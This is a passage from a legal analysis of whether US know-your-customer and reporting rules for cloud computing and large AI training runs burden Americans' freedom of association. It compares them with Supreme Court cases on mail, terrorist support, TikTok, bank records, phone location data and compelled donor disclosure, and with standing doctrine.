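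Like the reply card, a know-your-customer rule makes people identify themselves before they can do something lawful. But officials had picked out Lamont's mail because of its political content, and a recipient who returned the card told the government directly what he wanted to read. An identity form goes to a company and usually contains nothing about politics. *Lamont* would be a closer match for a rule that made Americans ask the Commerce Department for permission to use a model trained by a foreign political group.

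#### Working with designated terrorist groups

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court (2010) upheld limits on what Americans may do with certain foreigners. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a foreign organization that the secretary of state has designated as terrorist. Several American citizens and associations wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to settle disputes peacefully through international law and how to petition the United Nations. They also wanted to advocate for Kurds in Turkey and for Tamils in Sri Lanka, where another designated group was active.

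Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, rejected the government's view that the law regulated only conduct. Whether the Americans broke it would depend on what they said to the PKK, so he required more than intermediate scrutiny. The government still won, because Roberts accepted the judgment of Congress and the State Department that any support, however peaceful, frees up resources for violence and gives such groups legitimacy. He did not defer to the government on the meaning of the First Amendment, but he thought factual conclusions about national security must often rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence".

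The Americans also argued that the law violated their freedom of association. Roberts replied that it did not penalize association, since they could still join the PKK and promote its political goals. He left open whether Congress could extend the ban to domestic organizations. Breyer objected in dissent that coordinating with a political group is a form of association, just as membership is.

A government lawyer would argue that if the First Amendment permits a criminal ban on teaching international law, it surely permits an identity check. This has some force, because the check leaves people free to work with whomever they like. But Roberts gave weight to the ban's limits. It covered a small number of organizations, which the government had designated individually and which could challenge their designation in court. The State Department attributed more than 22,000 deaths to the insurgency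 of one of them, the PKK. By contrast, the 2024 proposal covers every foreign customer, including a Berlin newspaper that nobody suspects of anything. The November rule falls somewhere between, since it singles out countries rather than particular dangerous groups.

#### TikTok and Chinese control

The most recent of these cases, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), concerned a 2024 law that barred American companies from distributing or updating TikTok unless its US operations were separated from Chinese control. TikTok, its parent company ByteDance and a group of American users sued. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected their challenge a week after hearing argument.

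The Court assumed "without deciding" that the law required First Amendment scrutiny. A law about something other than speech can require such scrutiny if it falls disproportionately on people who are speaking. The Court accepted that losing an app with more than 170 million American users would burden those users' expression, but it thought the law's focus on a foreign adversary's control of a company might affect whether scrutiny applied.

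The government could use that uncertainty to argue that a rule about foreign access to computing power needs no special justification. If that argument failed, it could ask for a lower level of scrutiny, which the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* says courts usually apply to laws that burden expression only incidentally.

The Court assumed that scrutiny applied and chose intermediate scrutiny because the government's purpose, keeping China from collecting Americans' personal data, had nothing to do with what anyone said on TikTok. The justices cited *Humanitarian Law Project* in deferring to Congress's prediction that China might demand the data, which TikTok's lawyers called unlikely. They also let Congress reject milder measures such as disclosure requirements and limits on data sharing.

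The Supreme Court stressed that its holding was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate consideration. Congress had also enacted the TikTok law itself, by 352–65 in the House and 79–18 in the Senate. Courts defer to the executive on national security too, but the 2024 proposal and the November rule came from the Commerce Department alone, without a comparable vote in Congress.

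Two justices wrote separate opinions that would help Americans with foreign partners. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held outright that the First Amendment applied, partly because video creators have a right to associate with the publisher they prefer. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Americans keep their editorial freedom even when they decide what to say "in concert with a foreign adversary". He still voted to uphold the law because he found the danger to Americans' data compelling.

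### A company in China that rents computing power abroad

Suppose a company in Shenzhen rents 2,000 advanced chips in a Malaysian data center. The November rule would probably require a license for new shipments of such chips to that center, and the operator would have to find out who owns its customer. The Shenzhen company has almost no First Amendment claim because it is a foreign organization acting abroad. The Court repeated in a footnote to the TikTok decision that the First Amendment does not protect such an organization's speech abroad.

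A foreign company could try renting through a subsidiary incorporated in California. Kavanaugh's rule about separate corporations would help it, because the subsidiary is an American company with its own rights. But the November rule depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, and the TikTok decision suggests that courts will accept foreign control as a reason to treat an American company differently. The subsidiary would probably be able to raise a First Amendment claim but lose, particularly if it rented the chips for an ordinary commercial product.

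Foreign companies have better arguments under statutes. In 2020, federal judges blocked President Trump's executive order restrictions on TikTok because the restrictions exceeded his powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president control some foreign transactions in an emergency. The 2024 proposal relied partly on the same act. But the November rule is an export control, and Congress has exempted export controls from much of the law people usually use to sue federal agencies.

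### An American co-author on a foreign-led project

If the exile newspaper led the project to train a model in a minority's language from Berlin, and rented chips from an American operator, it would be a foreign customer under the 2024 proposal. If one of the three linguists taught in Ohio, her visits would appear in the operator's IP log even if the file didn't name her.

Her claim is arguable and the best of the three. She has full First Amendment rights, and the project exists to keep a persecuted people's language in use, so a court could well treat it as expressive association. Like Lamont, she can rely on her own rights, whatever rights the newspaper has. She might fear that the minority's government would learn of her work and punish her relatives, or that American officials would misread her foreign contacts.

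The proposal also gives Americans a reason to keep foreign partners off their accounts. According to the preamble to the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an operator would not have to verify the identity of customers on an account opened by or for an American unless someone added a foreign beneficial owner or resold part of the account to a foreigner. If the linguist opened the account herself and gave the newspaper's editor joint control, she would lose that exemption. A rule that makes an account more burdensome because of who joins it comes closer to regulating association than one that requires every customer to give a name.

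The government can reasonably answer that the burden is small and falls mainly on the editor, who has to prove his identity, and that the log may show only that somebody connected from Ohio. Foreign hackers could easily hide behind an American who opens accounts for them, so a rule that ignored foreign partners would not work. A judge who followed the TikTok decision would probably accept this reasoning, but one who followed the membership-list cases would ask why the log had to cover a project that nobody suspected.

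The linguist would be in a weaker position if she were an engineer whose startup was training a model with a company in Shenzhen. The November rule can cover customers from other countries who take part in such training. The right of association gives little protection to a commercial partnership, and the government's security concern would be more specific in her case.

### An American who has to show that she is not foreign

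Before a woman in Denver can rent a server, the operator must determine whether she is a U.S. person. She would not need to prove citizenship, because being in the United States is enough. The Department of Commerce also decided not to require national identification numbers, which it considered unduly burdensome and unnecessary. If she lived in Lisbon, her citizenship would matter more because she could not rely on her location.

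How much she would have to reveal is uncertain. The regulatory text calls for reasonable due diligence to establish her true identity. Under the preamble, operators would not have to verify Americans' identities, but they would have to collect basic identity details from every prospective customer. *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats those details as the minimum operators would have to collect, and only from potential foreign customers. The department asked the public whether the details would let operators tell foreigners from everyone else. If not, cautious operators might start asking for passports.

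If she wants the server to back up her photographs, her claim is weak. She is making a purchase, and the government can cite *Paxton* to argue that it may question Americans to find the foreigners it is entitled to regulate.

Her claim becomes arguable if she wants to publish an anonymous political website. *Lamont* is then a closer comparison, because she must identify herself before she can speak through her own server, though she would still be giving her name only to a supplier.

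She has a stronger objection to the operator keeping her details after the check, because once it knows that she is American, it no longer needs them for the purpose that justified asking. The department asked for comments on whether to require secure deletion for accounts that only U.S. persons own and can use. Deletion would remove much of the reason to fear the check, but perhaps not all of it, since Lamont won after the Post Office had stopped keeping its list.

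## The bank-records cases and company-ownership reporting

Americans who open a bank account already go through an identity check much like the one the woman in Denver would face. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, on which Egan and Heim modeled their scheme, makes banks identify their customers, keep records about them and report some of their transactions. The Supreme Court upheld the act in 1974, and in 1976 it held that customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in their banks' records. These decisions are the government's best precedents for a cloud rule, but neither decided whether freedom of association lets a group keep its records from officials.

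### What banks collect and report

A person who opens a bank account must give a name, date of birth, address and identification number, which for an American is normally a Social Security number. The bank must verify the customer's identity and keep these details for five years after the account closes. If the customer is a company, the bank generally has to identify one person who controls it and everyone who owns at least 25 percent of it, the same percentage as in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. Most of these identity rules came after the September 11, 2001 attacks, but the duties to keep records and report large cash transactions go back to the original act.

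| Duty | When it applies | Where the information goes |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Every new account | Stays with the bank |
| Record a transfer of funds | $3,000 or more | Stays with the bank, though some details travel to the recipient's bank |
| Report cash | More than $10,000 in a day | To the Treasury automatically |
| Report suspicious activity | $5,000 or more at a bank, generally $2,000 at a money transfer or currency exchange business | To the Treasury automatically |

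A bank must report activity as suspicious if, for example, it suspects that the money comes from a crime or can see no lawful purpose for a transaction. The law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report.

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) received about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2023. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement had opened only about 5 percent of the cash reports filed over the previous decade. That figure probably understates how much the reports are used, since some agencies download them in bulk and search their own copies.

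Figures that start from investigations look much better for the government. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found that in about 87 percent of the cases they recommended for prosecution in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, a bank or other business had filed a report connected to the main suspect. This is a far stronger record than California's in *Bonta*, though it does not prove that the reports were necessary.

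The $10,000 threshold has stayed the same since the early 1970s. Adjusted for inflation, it would now be more than $75,000, so banks report many transactions that would once have been too small to report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the department may raise the thresholds and consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). In November 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a plan to lower the record-keeping threshold for some cross-border transfers to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*.

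### The challenge to the Bank Secrecy Act

Congress passed the act because some large banks had stopped photographing the checks they handled, and because Americans were using secret foreign accounts to evade taxes and hide the proceeds of crime. The Treasury first ordered banks to copy every check. It soon exempted checks of $100 or less, which an official estimated made up 90 percent of personal checks.

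A bankers' association, a bank, several depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued. A three-judge trial court upheld the record-keeping and the reports on foreign transactions, but struck down the domestic cash reports because the act allowed the Treasury to demand details of almost any transaction. The Supreme Court upheld all three requirements 6–3 in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority that the trial court should have considered the reports the Treasury actually required, not those it might require later.

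Rehnquist concluded that the record-keeping was not a search or seizure. The bank was a party to every transaction it recorded, many banks had kept such records voluntarily, and the government could get them only through existing legal process, such as a subpoena. He thought the domestic cash reports were reasonable because they covered only unusually large transactions and asked for limited information. The depositors could not challenge those reports, since none of them claimed to have handled more than $10,000 in cash.

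#### The ACLU's claim

The ACLU relied on *NAACP v. Alabama* to argue that officials could use its bank records to identify its members and contributors. A group with a cloud account would make the same argument today.

Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, Rehnquist called the ACLU's claim premature. He explained that earlier groups had sued after officials demanded their records, whereas nobody had asked for the ACLU's. Without a real demand, the Court could not weigh the group's interest in confidentiality against the government's reasons. Rehnquist did not reply that the ACLU had given up its rights by using a bank.

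The ACLU also objected to the reports banks had to file. Rehnquist conceded that a duty to report makes such a claim less speculative than a duty to keep records. But the ACLU had told the Court only that it had accounts at a Wells Fargo office in San Francisco. It had not said that it regularly dealt in large amounts of cash, held foreign accounts or moved money across the border, so the Court did not know whether any report would mention it.

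The ACLU had a good answer on timing, because a bank might hand over the records without telling the group, which would then never get the chance to sue. Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out in dissent that this was already happening. A Justice Department official had told a Senate subcommittee in 1972 that the FBI looked at bank records without legal process "with some degree of frequency". The majority expressed no opinion on whether a bank had to notify its customer.

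The 2024 cloud proposal would require operators both to keep records and to report to the government. Because the operator would keep the identity-check files, the government could cite *Shultz* to argue that an association claim against the check is premature. But if a training report named a foreign customer's American partner, that partner could show that the government had received identifying information, which the ACLU could not show in *Shultz*.

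#### Powell's warning and the dissents

Justices Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun joined the majority, but Powell wrote in a concurrence for both of them that a significant extension of the reporting requirements would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions". He added that financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs, and he was especially worried about reports that reach officials without a judge's involvement. Rehnquist would have had only four votes without these two justices, so *Shultz* is weak support for reporting requirements that go much further than those of 1974.

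Justice William O. Douglas would have struck the act down. He wrote that "a person is defined by the checks he writes", because they identify his doctors, political allies, church and reading. He thought a law that gave the government such access to people's beliefs should be narrowly drawn, and that it was absurd to call every citizen's bank records highly useful to investigators. He also imagined the government demanding similar records from bookstores and hardware stores, since those records might help solve crimes too.

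Marshall argued that the seizure happens when the government forces a bank to copy a customer's checks, even if no official looks at them until later. Justice William Brennan objected to how much power Congress had given the Treasury secretary. Their arguments lost, but Douglas's demand for a narrowly drawn law is close to what the Court asked of California in 2021.

### The whiskey still and the third-party doctrine

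In January 1973 a fire broke out in a Georgia warehouse rented to Mitch Miller, and officials found a 7,500-gallon still and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Federal agents served subpoenas on two of Miller's banks. The banks showed the agents his records and gave them copies of some, without telling him. After his conviction, Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective and that the agents had seized his papers illegally.

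Miller lost 7–2 in *United States v. Miller* (1976). Justice Powell wrote for the majority that the records belonged to the banks, and that checks and deposit slips were business documents Miller had voluntarily shown to bank employees. He relied on a principle from the Court's cases about informers, that a person who reveals his affairs to someone else takes the risk that the other person will tell the government. In 1979 the Court applied the same reasoning, which became known as the third-party doctrine, to the numbers people dial on their telephones.

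Brennan objected in dissent that people do not really choose to share this information, because nobody can take part in modern economic life without a bank account. A cloud customer could make a similar but weaker argument, since many people manage without renting a server. The argument is stronger for people who want to train a large model, because hardly any of them can do so without renting chips.

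Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. The act normally requires federal agencies to use a subpoena, a warrant or another formal procedure to get a customer's bank records. They usually have to notify the customer, who then has a short time to object in court. The act does not apply to the reports required by the Bank Secrecy Act, and grand jury subpoenas are largely exempt too.

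The Right to Financial Privacy Act also protects only individuals and partnerships of five people or fewer. It therefore doesn't cover the ACLU or the NAACP, although an organization's account is the most likely to show who supports a cause. The Stored Communications Act covers all kinds of cloud customers, but officials can subpoena a customer's basic details without notifying the customer.

### Bank records that reveal a group

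Powell noted in a footnote to *Miller* that the depositor had made no First Amendment claim. He distinguished the subpoenas from a blanket reporting requirement like the one in *Buckley v. Valeo* and from an improper inquiry into protected association. The Court therefore did not decide whether officials may use a bank's records to identify the members of a group.

A court had decided that question against the government eight years earlier. In *Pollard v. Roberts* (1968), an Arkansas prosecutor investigating possible election offenses subpoenaed a bank's records on the state Republican Party, which would have shown who gave it money. A three-judge federal court blocked the subpoena because it would expose contributors to reprisals, and the Supreme Court affirmed without explanation. Rehnquist later cited the case next to *NAACP v. Alabama* in *Shultz*, without suggesting that the association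 claim was weaker because a bank held the records.

A Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the bank records of the United States Servicemen's Fund, which ran coffeehouses and underground newspapers for soldiers opposed to the Vietnam War. The group sued, arguing that the subpoena would violate the First Amendment by identifying its donors. In 1975 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding that claim, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work.

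#### The Colorado and Washington decisions

Appeals courts have disagreed about how to treat an association claim when a company holds the records. The 1983 Tenth Circuit decision that Strandburg relied on, *In re First National Bank, Englewood*, concerned a tax-protest group, the National Commodity and Barter Association. A grand jury had subpoenaed the group's bank records, and the trial judge had refused to block the subpoena. The appeals judges sent the case back for a hearing on whether disclosure would deter members. If it would, the government had to show a compelling need for the records.

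The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had taken the opposite approach in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. AT&T* (1978). Journalists wanted AT&T to warn them before it gave investigators records of their long-distance calls, which could expose confidential sources. They lost 2–1. Judge Malcolm Wilkey reasoned that in a good-faith criminal investigation, the First Amendment gave the journalists no more protection than the Fourth Amendment, which gave them none under the third-party doctrine.

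The Colorado decision fits the Supreme Court's cases better. The NAACP won in 1958 without proving an illegal search, and the charities in *Bonta* did not have to prove one either. If the First Amendment protected no more than the Fourth, both would have lost. *Reporters Committee* also concerned separate investigations of particular people, so it offers the government less support for a standing duty to report customers.

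The decision could still hurt a challenger, because opponents of federal rules often sue in Washington, where it remains a precedent. But the trial judge in the Salesforce dispute also sat in Washington, and he applied exacting scrutiny anyway.

### Phone locations and the limits of *Miller*

The Supreme Court first refused to extend the third-party doctrine to a major new kind of record in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). While investigating a series of store robberies, the FBI had obtained 127 days of location records from Timothy Carpenter's phone companies, containing 12,898 location points, or about 100 a day. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a 5–4 majority that the government generally needed a warrant for such records because they give a detailed history of a person's movements and phones create them automatically. He added that *Miller* still applied to the records it covered.

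The Supreme Court went further in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, the case about phones near a robbed credit union. The police had asked for only two hours of data, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), and Okello Chatrie had turned on Google's location history himself. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for six justices that he still had an expectation of privacy. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the majority left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant had been specific enough.

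A customer could try to extend these cases to an operator's log of IP addresses. Several appeals courts refused to protect IP addresses after *Carpenter*, partly because an address usually points to a city or an internet provider rather than a person's exact location. *Chatrie* strengthens the customer's argument, particularly against a log that covers years, but it helps much less with names and payment details.

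*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* weaken the general argument that people lose all constitutional protection for any information a company has about them. That is the main reason they matter to a First Amendment claim, although neither case decided one.

### Reports on $200 in cash

In March 2025, FinCEN ordered currency exchanges and money transfer businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, to help find drug cartels' money. A worker who sent his mother $250 in cash through one of these businesses would have appeared in a report. According to Orrick's *Ninth Circuit affirms preliminary injunction of FinCEN's reporting order* (2026), the agency raised the threshold to $1,000 in a second order that September.

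This looks like the kind of extension Powell warned about, although it was temporary and covered a small area. A federal judge in Texas found that the first order probably violated the Fourth Amendment and compared the order to a blunderbuss. The government had relied on *Shultz* and *Miller*, according to a case summary on the legal research site Midpage.

The Ninth Circuit ruled against FinCEN on procedural grounds in July 2026, in a case brought by Esperanza Gómez, who owns a small business in San Diego. McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* explains that the agency could not impose such broad duties without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments. The judges did not decide the Fourth Amendment claim. Papers, Please! (2026), a website critical of identity checks, complained that they had considered only the rights of the businesses, not those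 of their customers.

Bradley's *9th Circ. Rule Block Unlikely To Defer FinCEN Cartel Focus* (2026) reports that Judge Lucy Koh counted the loss of customers wary of the reports as part of the harm to Gómez's business. Judge Kenneth Lee dissented because he thought the evidence lacked financial detail.

The Institute for Justice (2026), which represents Gómez, said in September that FinCEN was scaling the program back but continuing it in states where appeals courts had not yet ruled. The Fifth Circuit was still considering a challenge from Texas. If the court reaches the constitutional question, its ruling could show how far *Shultz* applies to reports of small transactions.

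### Who owns a company

Until recently the government also planned to collect the names of the people behind most small companies in the United States. To stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous shell companies, the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on January 1, 2021, required companies to tell FinCEN who owned at least 25 percent of them or had substantial control over them. The reports had to include each person's name, date of birth, home address, and the number and image of an identity document.

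The Corporate Transparency Act's duty to report company owners began in January 2024 and covered tens of millions of companies. The act exempted most tax-exempt charities and political organizations, which meant that many of the groups with the strongest freedom-of-association claims never had to file. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to make cloud providers verify their customers' identities has no such exemption.

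#### The association claims

Several challengers argued that the act violated their First Amendment rights, but no appeals court fully decided their freedom-of-association claims. In the fall of 2024, federal judges in Oregon and Virginia refused to block the act in cases that included First Amendment claims. Both judges thought the challengers were unlikely to win. In the Virginia case, an organization representing homeowners' associations had warned that the reports would discourage volunteers from serving on the associations' boards. Both rulings were early decisions on requests for temporary relief, so they give the government limited support.

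A Texas case would have been a better test because the Libertarian Party of Mississippi was among the plaintiffs. In December 2024 the judge blocked the act nationwide because he thought Congress had exceeded its powers, but he did not decide the First Amendment claim. The Supreme Court suspended his order the next month.

#### The Eleventh Circuit's decision

A small-business group won the first major ruling against the act in March 2024, when an Alabama judge held that Congress had no power to pass it. He did not rule on the group's First and Fourth Amendment claims. The Eleventh Circuit reversed his decision on December 16, 2025. According to Cranfill Sumner's *The Eleventh Circuit Upholds the CTA, But the Compliance Picture Remains Unsettled*, the appeals court reasoned that the act regulates economic activity because it limits what companies can do anonymously after they form.

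The Eleventh Circuit also rejected the claim that the act was, in general, an unreasonable search. This was an important gain for the government because a Michigan judge had accepted a Fourth Amendment claim that March. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) expected the decision to affect anti-money-laundering rules in general.

The Commerce Department could quote the decision to support a cloud rule, since renting servers under a false name is economic activity too. But the decision concerned Congress's power and the Fourth Amendment. A law can pass both tests and still burden association, as the federal restriction on communist mail did in *Lamont*. The Eleventh Circuit sent the case back to the trial court, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Corporate Transparency Act, source of BOI reporting mandate, held constitutional*.

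#### The exemption of American companies

By then the Treasury had dropped most of the reporting requirement it was defending. In March 2025 it exempted companies formed in the United States, and a final rule made the exemption permanent on August 14, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that only some foreign companies registered to do business in the country still have to report, and only about their foreign owners. FinCEN also announced it would delete the information it had collected about Americans.

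The government told the Supreme Court that the new rule might make the small-business group's case moot, according to MLex's *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot*. The group replied that a future administration could require the reports again, according to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*. West Virginia and 24 other states supported the group. In October 2026 the Court declined to hear this case and another, brought by the National Federation of Independent Business, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*. The Court did not rule on the merits, so the Eleventh Circuit's decision stands in its region and the association question remains open.

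The exemption gives challengers of a cloud rule some useful evidence. If the Treasury can fight money laundering without a file on American owners, a judge may ask why the Commerce Department needs operators to keep a file on American renters. Commerce could reply that the Treasury changed its policy without admitting that the information was useless, and that banks still collect much of it. It could add that its own proposal would exempt verified Americans from most duties.

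### From bank accounts to cloud accounts

#### Purpose

Bank reporting rules help investigators find crimes such as money laundering and tax evasion. The comparison with banks fits the 2024 identity check well, because the check is meant to help investigators trace hackers who rent American servers. Training a large AI model, however, is generally lawful. Reports on training runs would warn officials about a potentially harmful model before anyone has committed a crime or even finished the model.

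A court could accept prevention as an important interest, especially where national security is involved. But the government in *Shultz* could show that Americans were already using secret accounts to break the law, while a department defending training reports would have to rely more on predictions. Recent AI-assisted cyberattacks would make those predictions easier to support.

#### Sensitivity

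A bank statement usually reveals much more about a person than a cloud operator's identity file does. Over a year, statements can show her doctor, her church, her newspaper and every cause she gives money to. If the Constitution allows banks to copy checks, it is hard to see why the Fourth Amendment would forbid a cloud operator to record a customer's name.

For a group, the difference is smaller. The Republican Party's bank records in *Pollard* would have named its contributors, and the log of a shared cloud account can help identify a group's active members. The cloud records will normally lead to fewer people, but those people may be more deeply involved than someone who donated $20 once.

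A large cloud rental also suggests to officials that a customer is training a model, which they could not learn from a check. An advocacy group may have told nobody about such a project.

#### Number of people

Nearly every adult in the United States has a bank account, while far fewer people rent servers directly, so the 2024 identity check would affect fewer people than the banks' identity rules. But the check would apply to every customer, even one starting a free trial, so what Rehnquist said about unusually large transactions could not be used to defend it.

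Reports on large training runs would affect far fewer customers still. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, an operator might file a handful of reports a year, compared with the 20 million cash reports that FinCEN receives. The small number would help the government show that it is not repeating California's main mistake, which was collecting information about everyone. It may also make each report more noticeable, since officials would probably read every one, while any given cash report probably goes unread.

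#### History of regulation

Banks were under close supervision long before 1970. Many depend on a government charter and federal deposit insurance, and by then the Treasury had required reports on large cash transactions for nearly 30 years. Rehnquist relied partly on this history when he upheld the act. People expect a bank to ask who they are when they open an account, and most have never opened one without being asked.

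Cloud operators have no comparable history. They keep names and payment details for their own business, which helps the government's case, but many have let people rent a small server with little more than an email address and a payment card. A rule ending this practice would take away a kind of anonymity that customers now have. The government could answer that every regulated industry was once unregulated, and that before 1970 banks also had customers who preferred secrecy.

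That answer works better under the Fourth Amendment, where courts ask what privacy people can reasonably expect, than against an association claim. Arkansas's long-standing authority over its teachers did not save its affidavit law in *Shelton*. The Bank Secrecy Act's identity checks and reports are decades old, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether they are narrowly tailored when they expose a group's members, because the ACLU sued before it could point to a subpoena or a report.

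## Showing that disclosure deters people, and who may sue

The ACLU's lawsuit over its bank records came too early. A federal court hears a case only if the person suing has standing, which means she must show a concrete injury, present or imminent, that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. A customer challenging a KYC rule would have to show standing before a judge considered whether the rule was narrowly tailored. If she could show only a fear that officials might one day read an operator's files, the court would probably dismiss her case before reaching that question.

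### The subpoena to First Choice

Her best recent precedent is *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, the April 2026 decision on New Jersey's subpoena. Matthew Platkin, then the state's attorney general, had published a consumer alert accusing anti-abortion pregnancy centers of deception. The alert invited complaints, but nobody complained about First Choice. Platkin still demanded 28 categories of documents from the group, including any that identified donors who had given by means other than one particular web page. He later said officials could contact donors to find out whether First Choice might have misled them into thinking it provided abortions.

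The lower federal courts dismissed First Choice's lawsuit because no state court had yet ordered it to hand anything over. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that the subpoena was already discouraging donors, because First Choice could tell them only that "their privacy might be protected—or it might not", as quoted in Constitutional Law Reporter's *Unanimous Court Rules NJ Faith-based Pregnancy Centers Can Challenge Subpoenas* (2026).

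The evidence consisted of two declarations. In one, some donors said they would have been less likely to give if they had known that a hostile attorney general might get their names and contact details. In the other, First Choice's director said the subpoena made it harder to recruit new donors. New Jersey rebutted neither declaration, and Gorsuch added that judges may make commonsense inferences about how donors behave.

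New Jersey argued that its subpoenas impose no duty until a court enforces them. Gorsuch replied that this subpoena "commanded" First Choice to produce the records and threatened it with contempt, so reasonable donors would take it seriously. The state also stressed that it had exempted gifts made through one web page. Gorsuch answered that standing depends on whether the state burdened association at all.

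Finally, New Jersey said it would keep the donors' names confidential. No court had yet ordered it to, and Gorsuch thought the names could leak even under an order. As in *Bonta*, disclosure to officials alone could also deter donors. Gorsuch asked whether Alabama could have saved its case against the NAACP by promising to keep the membership list to itself.

The Court did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful and sent the case back to the Third Circuit. It also assumed that the facts First Choice alleged were true, as judges do at this early stage, but a group must eventually prove its allegations to win.

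McDonnell (2026), in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, also notes that the Court did not discuss prudential ripeness, a doctrine judges created to turn away cases they consider premature even when the Constitution would let them proceed. McDonnell, whose organization filed a brief supporting First Choice, thinks the Court implicitly abandoned the doctrine. That may be too optimistic, and the government could still raise prudential ripeness against an early challenge to a KYC rule.

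A federal judge in West Virginia halted a similar investigation for 14 days in October 2026. The state's attorney general had subpoenaed ten years of files from two environmental groups. He withdrew his demand for their funders' names, but still wanted to know which board members they shared and which coalitions they had joined. Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026) quotes the judge's conclusion that the subpoenas trespassed on freedom of association. The ruling was preliminary, but it would help a group whose cloud account revealed its partners rather than its donors.

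### When fear of surveillance was not enough

After soldiers helped suppress the Detroit riots of 1967, Army Intelligence began collecting information about political activity across the country and storing it in a computer data bank in Maryland. Most of the information came from the news media and other publications, though agents also attended public meetings. A group of people sued, arguing that the system's existence deterred them from speaking and associating. They had taken many of their facts from a magazine article and did not claim that the Army had taken any specific action against them.

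The plaintiffs in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) lost 5–4. The Supreme Court held that a "subjective 'chill'" cannot replace a specific present harm or the threat of one. Chief Justice Warren Burger distinguished earlier cases such as *Lamont* (the case about communist mail) because in those the government had used "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory" power against the people who sued.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that let the government intercept communications between people in the United States and foreigners abroad. Some said they had stopped discussing sensitive matters by phone and had flown overseas to talk in person. They lost 5–4 because they could not show that interception of their own conversations was "certainly impending". The majority added that people cannot create standing by spending money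 to avoid a harm that may never happen.

The Texas Law Review article *Chill* criticizes this reasoning because the National Security Agency does not tell people when it intercepts their calls, so nobody could have met the requirement. It contrasts *Clapper* with *Meese v. Keene* (1987), in which a man sued over the government's labeling of three foreign films as "political propaganda". The Court let him sue because he had shown that exhibiting the films, as he wanted to do, would hurt his reputation and his chances of reelection. The article concludes that justices invoke or dismiss deterrence depending on whether it supports the result they want.

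The cases seem less arbitrary when compared by what the government required of the plaintiffs. Those in *Laird* and *Clapper* did not have to do anything, but Lamont had to return a card and First Choice had to produce documents.

### Where a duty on operators fits

A KYC rule compels the operator directly and the customer only indirectly, so a customer's standing to sue may depend on which part of the rule she challenges.

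She has the best case against the identity check itself. Under the 2024 proposal, she would have to identify herself or go without the server, a choice much like Lamont's. *Laird* should not prevent her from suing, because she would not be complaining about information officials had gathered on their own.

Her case against the stored file is weaker, because it is possible that nobody will ever ask the operator for it. The government would cite *Clapper*, and also *Shultz* to argue that her claim is premature. She could answer that First Choice did not know whether its donors' names would be disclosed either, but the state had already demanded those names. An American whose name was due to appear in one of the 2024 training reports would face a much more definite threat.

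A general rule can injure a particular group that has to comply with it. The government would also point out that a rule for every customer singles out nobody, and Gorsuch distinguished *Laird* partly because New Jersey had targeted First Choice. But California's rule singled out no charity either, and the Court still decided the charities' challenge in *Bonta*.

Gorsuch's commonsense inference was about people who support advocacy groups. No precedent requires a judge to assume that people stop renting servers when they have to give their names, and customers give their names to companies every day. A cloud customer would therefore be wise to bring evidence of deterrence from the beginning.

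A customer who sues must also show that the rule, not the operator's own business practice, causes her injury. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court refused to decide whether officials had unlawfully pressed social media companies to remove posts, partly because the companies had their own reasons for removing them. Cloud operators similarly collect names, payment details and IP addresses for their own purposes. If an operator would ask for the same details anyway, striking down the rule would not help its customer.

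A customer who challenges the rule should focus on what it adds, such as verifying her identity, naming beneficial owners, or keeping records for years after an account closes. The ideal plaintiff would be an advocacy group that rents from a provider that asks for little more than an email address and a payment card.

The 2024 identity check was only a proposal, so a court would almost certainly refuse to hear a challenge to it until the Commerce Department issued a final rule. The November 2026 export rule is in force, but its license requirement depends on a small class of foreign companies, few of which have First Amendment rights. An American who had to disclose her ownership in order to rent cloud computing on a large scale would be a better plaintiff, if she could show that disclosure would expose a protected association.

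### Customers, members, operators and trade associations

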